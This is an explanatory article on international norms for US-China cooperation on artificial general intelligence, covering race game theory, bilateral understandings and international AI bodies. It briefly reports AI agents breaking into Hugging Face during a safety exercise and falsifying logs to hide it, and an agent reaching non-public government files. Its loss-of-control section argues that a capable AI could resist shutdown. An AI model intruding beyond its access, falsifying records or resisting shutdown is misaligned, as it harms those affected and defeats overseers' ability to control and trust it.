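# International Norms for Cooperation Between States on Artificial General Intelligence

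## Why rules between states for AGI are at issue

International norms on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are shared expectations about how states should behave while they, or companies in their territory, build AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Few exist. The United States and China, the two countries leading AI development, agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they added a dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. No common regime binds the two countries. Governments, scholars and AI companies disagree about whether states need more rules than these, and what those rules should be.

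### The terms

AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A single system would qualify if it could draft a contract, trace a fault in a bank's software, plan a chemistry experiment and do most other mental work as well as people who do it for a living. Some writers use a stricter standard. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) measure AGI against the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. One example would be a system that could design better weapons than any laboratory and argue more persuasively than any diplomat.

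The word "superintelligence" has recently gained another meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. A US-Chinese "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a dialogue about AI in general. In the scholarly arguments about a race, the word keeps its older meaning.

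Compute is the processing capacity, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. One such chip is Nvidia's H200, which the US government has allowed the company to ship to China under certain conditions.

A norm need not be binding or even written down; the 2024 understanding on nuclear command is an example. A regime is a set of rules, procedures and bodies that states accept for one subject. The regime around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes the treaty text, regular review conferences and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, for instance by sending inspectors to count warheads. Deterrence can work without an agreement. One state discourages another from acting by threatening a response that would do more harm than the act is worth, as nuclear powers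 do when they promise to strike back. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to answer an attack already under way. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example.

The Los Angeles Times reported that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as close to theoretical. By May 2026, it reported, both governments were exploring a revival of the talks, alarmed by the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model that officials and the industry regard as an unprecedented cyberweapon. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the episode as a sign of what such a channel would be for. Forecasts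 of AGI itself are less definite. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect AGI within a decade, Rendall and colleagues note.

### How two cautious states end up in a race

Political scientists call the underlying difficulty the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes other states less safe, and they respond in kind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasted this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without endangering their neighbours. States have fewer such harmless precautions. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended.

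Take two states, A and B. Each builds advanced AI, and neither can read the other's intentions.

1. A pays for a large AI programme. Its reasons are defensive: it wants to find the holes in its own computer networks before somebody else does.
2. B can see the data centres and the chip orders. It cannot see the purpose, and a system that finds holes in A's networks will find them in B's as well.
3. A says that it means no harm. B has no way to rely on this, because no authority stands above both states to punish a broken promise. Even an honest promise may not last, since leaders cannot bind their successors.
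4. B compares its two possible mistakes. If it builds and A was harmless, B has wasted money. If it holds back and A was hostile, B may face a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. So B builds.
5. A sees B's programme grow, takes it as evidence of hostility, and speeds up its own.

Neither government in this story is aggressive, yet both end up less safe than they began. If A wanted to dominate B, restraint by B would be a blunder, and at step 2 B cannot tell whether A wants this.

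Jervis found an example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain if only Britain built, would be much worse off if only Russia built, and would end up where it started if both built, after each had spent a good deal of money. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Norms on AGI are an attempt to make states consider the equivalent option, in which none of them builds it, and to make that option safe to choose.

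How hard that is depends on how the two sides rank the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the ranking that advocates of racing tend to assume:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it in a single round, because a state certain that its rival will hold back would still gain by racing.

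Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table is wrong about AGI. They hold that racing is too risky to be in any state's interest, even the likely winner's. If the risks make racing alone worse than mutual restraint, the game becomes what Jervis calls a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but who lose the stag if one leaves to chase a rabbit. Every state then prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. States may still race, but they would do so because they fear being the only one to hold back, which remains the worst outcome, rather than because they hope to gain an advantage. Good information about what the other side is doing may therefore be enough to secure restraint, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the parties also need some way to remove the advantage of cheating.

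Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that the dilemma is most severe when a state that wrongly trusts another could lose everything. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, but Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, could not. American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb similarly argued that their country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while the programme's advocates denied this. A state that believes AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage is in Austria's position. Jervis also argues that the dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI because outsiders cannot count it as they count planes or missiles, and Rendall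 and colleagues describe current measurements of what AI systems can do as imprecise and often off target.

### The three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI or superintelligence carries three dangers: a rival may overtake the state that started the race, the race may trigger a war, and humans may lose control of the AI.

The simplest risk of racing is being overtaken. At most one party can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Advocates of racing share this fear but conclude that the country must run faster. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could push China into one. Their reply depends on their reading of China, which they limit to what China says and does in public.

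AI could lead to war in several ways. It speeds up military operations and leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that is falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two governments might each enter a confrontation believing they would win. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might attack before that happened.

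The authors are cautious about this last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks on a rival's programme might not work, and it is hard to picture either Washington or Beijing going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They expect the temptation to attack to be strongest if one side's AI were visibly in an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI systems help build better AI systems faster. The two powers could come into conflict regardless over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

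Loss of control, a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, has no real counterpart in earlier arms races. The argument is that developers reward a system for what it does, mostly without knowing why it does it, so a system that behaves well in tests may be pursuing something other than what its makers wanted. More resources and a better chance of survival help with almost any goal, so a system much cleverer than its makers would have reasons to resist being switched off, and the means to do so. Racing makes this worse because AGI can be built faster without regard for safety. Each competitor has less time for safety research and more reason for secrecy, and the least careful one can determine the outcome for everyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that competition also makes the problem harder to fix, because mistrust blocks credible verification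 and the rivals' hacking of each other makes their systems more fragile.

How likely this is remains in dispute. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though such AI could seek power without succeeding in taking it. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that same year and concluded that extreme confidence was hard to justify in either direction. Even if the probability is low, this danger differs from the other two because a state that can hope to gain from its rival's defeat has nothing to gain from that rival losing control of a superintelligence.

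### What states could tell each other

That common interest gives rivals a reason to share information. What they might share falls into four kinds.

| What a state shares | What the receiver gains | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | Time to limit the damage, and less chance of taking an accident for an attack | Exposing a weakness, or the way it learned of the incident |
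| Safety research | Better means of keeping its own AI under control | Helping a rival to field powerful AI that it could not otherwise have trusted |
| Facts about its own capabilities | A measured picture in place of a worst-case guess | Revealing that it is behind, or so far ahead that the rival takes fright |
| Statements of intent | A forecast, and a standard to hold the sender to | Tying its own hands while the rival stays free |

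Warnings about AI incidents are the least demanding form of cooperation for either side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments would want the victim's side to learn quickly, and believe, that nobody had ordered the attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a channel for such warnings would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

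Sharing safety research between rival states has a Cold War precedent. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Rendall and colleagues think that states could share solutions to the problem of controlling AI in the same way, and that doing so would also signal a wish to avoid a race. There is some official interest in this kind of exchange. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release.

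Facts about capabilities bear most directly on the security dilemma, since ignorance of the other side's capabilities drives steps 2 to 5 above. They are also the most awkward to share, because the receiver cannot easily check them and the truth can be alarming. If Rendall and colleagues are right about when a preventive attack becomes tempting, a state's frank report that its AI had begun to improve itself rapidly could be the most dangerous message on the list.

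Statements of intent are easy to make, and a government that planned to cheat would say the same things as one that did not, so they are weak evidence on their own. They are more credible when a government backs them with action, such as admitting inspectors or sharing useful safety research.

### Four views of what to do

Some people want the United States to reach AGI first and refuse common rules that might slow it down. They argue that the leader can protect itself and can give up some of its lead to work on safety. Advocates of deterrence want each state to expect rivals to disable its project if it seeks dominance, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Supporters of information sharing argue that rivals can keep competing while warning each other of dangerous incidents and passing on what they learn about keeping AI under control. Others want states to agree not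 to build the most dangerous systems, under terms that each can verify. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

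## What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, American and Chinese leaders had reached four understandings on AI. They had agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. None of the four is a treaty or has a published means of verification.

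### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's science ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry supported its delegation. In Geopolitechs' reading, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI. This difference may partly explain why, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese officials showed so little interest in worries about runaway AI.

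No second round followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass without one, given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents had occurred. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Biden and Xi Jinping did reach one understanding in that time. In November 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding is fairly clear because it is narrow. A decision to use nuclear weapons is rare, only a few people can make it, and nobody has to argue about whether it is important enough to count. But the understanding does not cover the AI systems that inform the decision. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to an attack, and an AI system that has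 analysed the radar data reports with 98 percent confidence that missiles are on their way. Only the president can give the order, so a human is in control, as the two leaders agreed, but the system's report would largely determine the decision.

AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, said afterwards that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments should start a dialogue about it. Bessent had already said so, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Xinhua's report does not give a date for the first session, an agenda or the names of delegates. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left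 unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, the editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the channels the two governments had just announced.

### The two texts of September 2026

The dialogue began inside the trade negotiations. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead those negotiations, and their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before and at the start of a state visit by Xi. China's Commerce Ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during this round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. A few days later the ministry added that Bessent and He would lead the AI dialogue as well, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. (The ministry was counting from the start of the new dialogue and leaving out Geneva.)

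Bessent told CNBC that in these talks he and the vice premier had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He hoped they would work out protocols for the main risks, including out-of-control AI agents and non-state groups, including those in cyberspace. A later list of his topics, in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, also includes the spread of biological weapons capabilities to such groups.

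National security officials and diplomats led for the United States in 2024, and the Treasury secretary did in 2026. The trade talks offer regular meetings between senior officials, which the Geneva talks never had, but they also tie AI to tariffs. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the two governments could also lose their forum for AI. Neither Bessent nor He commands military forces, though they would later have to work out the details of the military understanding.

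Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Xi's remarks at the White House differed in tone. He said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

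Each government then published its own list of results. The White House issued a fact sheet late on 25 September, and The Korea Times quoted its lines on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese list a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
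| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
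| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably settled most of the wording together. The two texts' descriptions of the channel differ only in the name of the technology. Both governments say they have agreed to establish the channel, so it may not exist yet.

The difference over the date is small. Read strictly, "by November" means before the month begins, but the Commerce Ministry understood the deadline as the end of November, and American officials later planned for the exchange to happen that month as well.

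The two governments disagree, though politely, about the name. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry would neither confirm nor deny this. It kept writing "AI" but said that China "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Both texts cover the same technology, but someone could later read "super intelligence" in the American text in its older, scholarly sense, and the channel would then cover none of the incidents that have happened so far.

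The Chinese list includes a further promise below its eight items, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but an autonomous drone ramming a ship in the South China Sea would be both a military accident and an AI incident. Neither government has explained which communication line it would use in that case.

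CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### A speech, a summit and a session nobody has confirmed

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard both countries against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Besides the exchange of testing practices, he expected the two sides to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The speech contained no new agreement, and his remarks about the channel repeated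 the September texts.

Outside observers did not expect much more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third meeting of the year. In his opening remarks, as Ng reported them, Trump spoke about energy, Iran, trade and farmers. He later said that he and Xi had agreed that it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He did not say which guardrails, at least in that report. In September he had been reluctant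 to add any because they could make the United States lose its lead, so his position may have shifted somewhat. But the remark is vague enough to fit almost any policy, and that same week he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

On the same day, the two presidents joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration's decisions. China has long refused to discuss three-way nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. If China will not negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, which inspectors know how to count, limits on military software will be even harder to negotiate.

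The next session of the AI dialogue was due after the summit. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, and their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants online and in person. It remains unconfirmed whether they met that day and who attended.

Military contacts continued alongside the AI talks. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group discussed unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). The memorandum promised in September was still unfinished, slowed by disagreements within the US administration. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with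 China. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What Bessent said about military AI

The most far-reaching of the four understandings rests on a television interview. On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC what the presidents had agreed, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) printed his words. He put the point in three ways:

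- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision a machine makes. The second covers only major actions, but from beginning to end. The third covers only the start of a major operation. Anyone drafting an agreement would have to choose one. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so it would be unfair to read much into his wording, but there is no better text. VOA pointed out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

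The Chinese foreign ministry gave a weaker account of the meeting, writing that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The ministry's statement is close to what Xi had already said at the White House in September. A general promise of human control would cover armies too, so the statement is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. For now, Bessent, a member of the American cabinet, is the only source for the claim that China has accepted a rule on major military operations.

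If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the one Biden reached. It would cover conventional war, where armies already use AI to find objects in drone footage and assess threats, and perhaps cyberattacks. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it. In the same interview he argued that American AI companies must stay ahead, and days earlier his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. These positions are compatible, because two states can compete for better weapons while both preferring that no machine starts a war.

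### How firm the commitments are

A commitment can fail if the parties dispute that they made it, disagree about what it means, or have no agreed way to carry it out, or if one of them breaks it without the other noticing. The table shows whether each of these problems applies to what the two governments have said, including the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects.

| Commitment | Is it written? | Are its terms defined? | Is there a procedure? | Could the other side see a breach? |
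|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | In the governments' accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty | The decision is clear; "control" is open | None made public | Not without seeing inside the rival's command system |
| Dialogue on AI (May and September 2026) | Yes, in both September texts | Only as "risks and benefits" | Two lead officials and a month for the next session | Yes, if the rival stays away |
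| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, in both September texts | No, "incident" is open | None made public | Only by learning of the incident in another way |
| Humans involved in major military operations (November 2026) | No | No | None made public | Rarely |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Only in Bessent's speech, as an expectation | No | None made public | There is no promise to break yet |

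The dialogue does best because it requires the least of the two governments. Each can tell whether the other attended, though the public sometimes cannot, as the lack of news about 27 November illustrates. A government could also attend every session without revealing anything useful.

The United States and China have agreed to the channel in writing but have not defined which incidents it covers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. In written comments to the news agency AFP, published by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu suggested three candidates: a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, and a market crash. Neither government has agreed to report any of these, so either could keep quiet about one without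 breaking the agreement. Wu also asked who would staff each end of the channel.

The two understandings on human control do worst on the last test, but verification matters more for the one covering conventional war than for the one covering nuclear weapons. Each state has strong reasons of its own to keep a machine from launching its nuclear weapons, whatever the other does. In conventional war, each is tempted to give up human control, because a side whose machines wait for a human may lose to a side whose machines do not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents.

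### A case: the radar and the ship

Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work in practice, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. The two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

Two states, A and B, are in a crisis over an island. An AI system working for A draws up a plan to destroy the radars along B's coast with 300 drones. A's commander reads a one-page summary for two minutes and approves it. Forty minutes later, some of the drones detect a radar on a ship that was not in the plan. The system classifies it as a target and sinks it, with 80 sailors on board, before anyone in A's headquarters knows about the ship.

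Whether A kept the agreement depends on what the rule covers. If it covers only the launch of a major operation, A kept it, because the commander approved the attack before it began. If it bars AI from acting autonomously in major actions, the answer depends on whether the sinking was a major action of its own or a detail of the larger one. If it requires humans to be involved in every military decision, A broke it. But any modern navy would find that rule hard to accept. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would often be too slow, and the rule as Bessent worded it would forbid them.

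The two governments could define "major" by size, such as the number of weapons. This would be easy to apply and would cover the attack by 300 drones, but not a single drone that sinks a ship, which could also start a war. They could define it by consequences instead, but a commander often learns those only afterwards. A list of targets might work better. Both sides could agree that a human must approve any attack on a crewed ship, a satellite, a power grid or a nuclear command post, however few weapons it takes. An officer could check the list before an attack, although it would leave out any target that neither side had thought of.

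"Involved" is just as open to interpretation. The Czech report asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole. An officer who watches the drones and can call them back would fall somewhere in between. None of these arrangements helps much if the person has no time to think. The commander with the one-page summary was involved, but he could not have found a mistake in the plan in two minutes. Liao fears that without clear rules on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

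B has lost a ship and has to decide how to respond. It can see the drones but cannot tell whether a person chose the target. A could explain through the incident channel, which is meant for this sort of message, that no human had ordered the sinking. But under a strict version of the military understanding, A would also be admitting that it had broken that understanding, so it might prefer to say nothing. To avoid this, the two sides would have to agree in advance not to treat a prompt and honest report of an accident as proof of bad faith.

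## The international bodies that exist in place of a common regime

Besides the understandings between Washington and Beijing, there are nine international bodies and series of talks on AI. They publish scientific assessments, compare ways of testing models, issue declarations and, in a few cases, write treaties. None of the nine can inspect a leading developer or penalise a government that ignores it.

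### What a regime does

A regime sets rules, gathers information, checks whether members keep the rules, settles disputes and responds to breaches. The nuclear non-proliferation regime does all of this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons. Those states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site. If a state and the inspectors disagree about a suspicious building, the agency's board considers the dispute. The board can also report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. None of this stopped North Korea from building a bomb, but inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations in 1992, giving other governments 14 years' warning before its first nuclear test.

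In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The existing bodies offer Australia much less than a regime like the nuclear one would. Under such a regime, Australia could have cited a rule that the United States had accepted, asked inspectors to examine OpenAI's safeguards, and gone to a board if Washington disputed the facts.

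| Body | Members | The US and China | Powers | Military AI | A recent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all regions | Experts from both; the US voted against the panel's appointment | Publishes assessments | Excluded | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Open to both | Discussion | Excluded | First session, July 2026 |
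| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | China took part in the 2026 edition; the US did not back it | Publishes assessments | Not its subject | Second edition, February 2026 |
| AI summits | Differ each time | Both signed the first declaration | Non-binding pledges | Not their subject | Fourth summit, India, February 2026 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founded by nine countries and the EU | The US only | Joint tests, shared methods | Not its subject | Agreed testing practices, February 2026 |
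| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding states | China only | Council votes, no enforcement | Excluded | China ratified, November 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | European and other states | The US signed but has not ratified; China has not signed | Binds states that ratify | Excluded | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Differ each time | Neither signed in 2026 | Non-binding pledges | Its subject | Third summit, Spain, February 2026 |
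| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention | Both | Drafts by consensus | Its subject | Report due, November 2026 |

### Many declarations and few rules

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of the most capable AI systems. South Korea and France hosted the next two summits. All three produced only non-binding pledges, as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* noted. In Paris in 2025, China signed the non-binding closing statement, but the United States refused.

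The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has written a binding treaty on AI. States that ratify it must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report to one another on how they do so. Even if both powers joined, the treaty would do little about a race between them, because it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt anything they do to protect national security.

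The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) may write rules later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Ten of the signatories were African, twelve were Asian, and the rest included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By August, China's foreign minister put the number of founders at 38.

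The text of the agreement is public. Anna Sytnik's commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Интеллектуальное большинство*, explains that any state may join and each member has one vote in the council. The council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI and aims to help align technical standards. China was the first to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reported that Russia accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November. It is less clear whether the agreement itself is in force.

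The UN panel found more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines for AI, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). They are inconsistent with one another, and people have rarely tested whether they work.

### Military AI gets separate treatment

Several of the civilian bodies exclude military AI outright, which leaves the subject to two other forums. One is a series of summits on responsible military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, in The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The other forum is a group of government experts in Geneva, who have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States,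 China and Russia all attend, and because the group works by consensus, any of the three can block a text.

Some governments want the Security Council to take the lead instead. In September 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, asked it to help ensure that armies do not use AI without human oversight, WSOC-TV reported. A year earlier, Guterres had told the Council that algorithms had reportedly already been used in life-and-death decisions. In *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*, he called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons particularly alarming.

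This split is awkward because the same model can find security flaws in a bank's software and in an air defence network. The UN panel's mandate allows it to describe the first use but not the second.

### Who gathers information

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue together in August 2025. At the panel's first meeting, in March 2026, Guterres asked its members to replace competing claims with shared facts, according to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, covered seven fields, from AI science to human rights. The panel warned that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is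 clear. Its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel reviews existing research and cannot order a company to hand over test results. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has the same limit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

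The International Network comes closer to producing new evidence because its members are government institutes that test AI models themselves. In 2025 they ran a joint test of AI agents. But China is not a member. If a Chinese institute declared a Chinese model safe, American testers could not readily compare its results with their own, because the two sides have not agreed on how to run the tests.

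Few countries have a working system for exchanging warnings of AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) rated 24 countries on 22 indicators of how well they are prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Zeng Yi works at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge. The World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, published the report, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

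The researchers searched laws, official announcements and membership lists to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They used the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements". To reach tier A on the indicator for cross-border notification and joint exercises, a country must have taken part since 2024 in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. It must also have signed an information-sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI, or have issued a warning or guidance jointly with a foreign institution.

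| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
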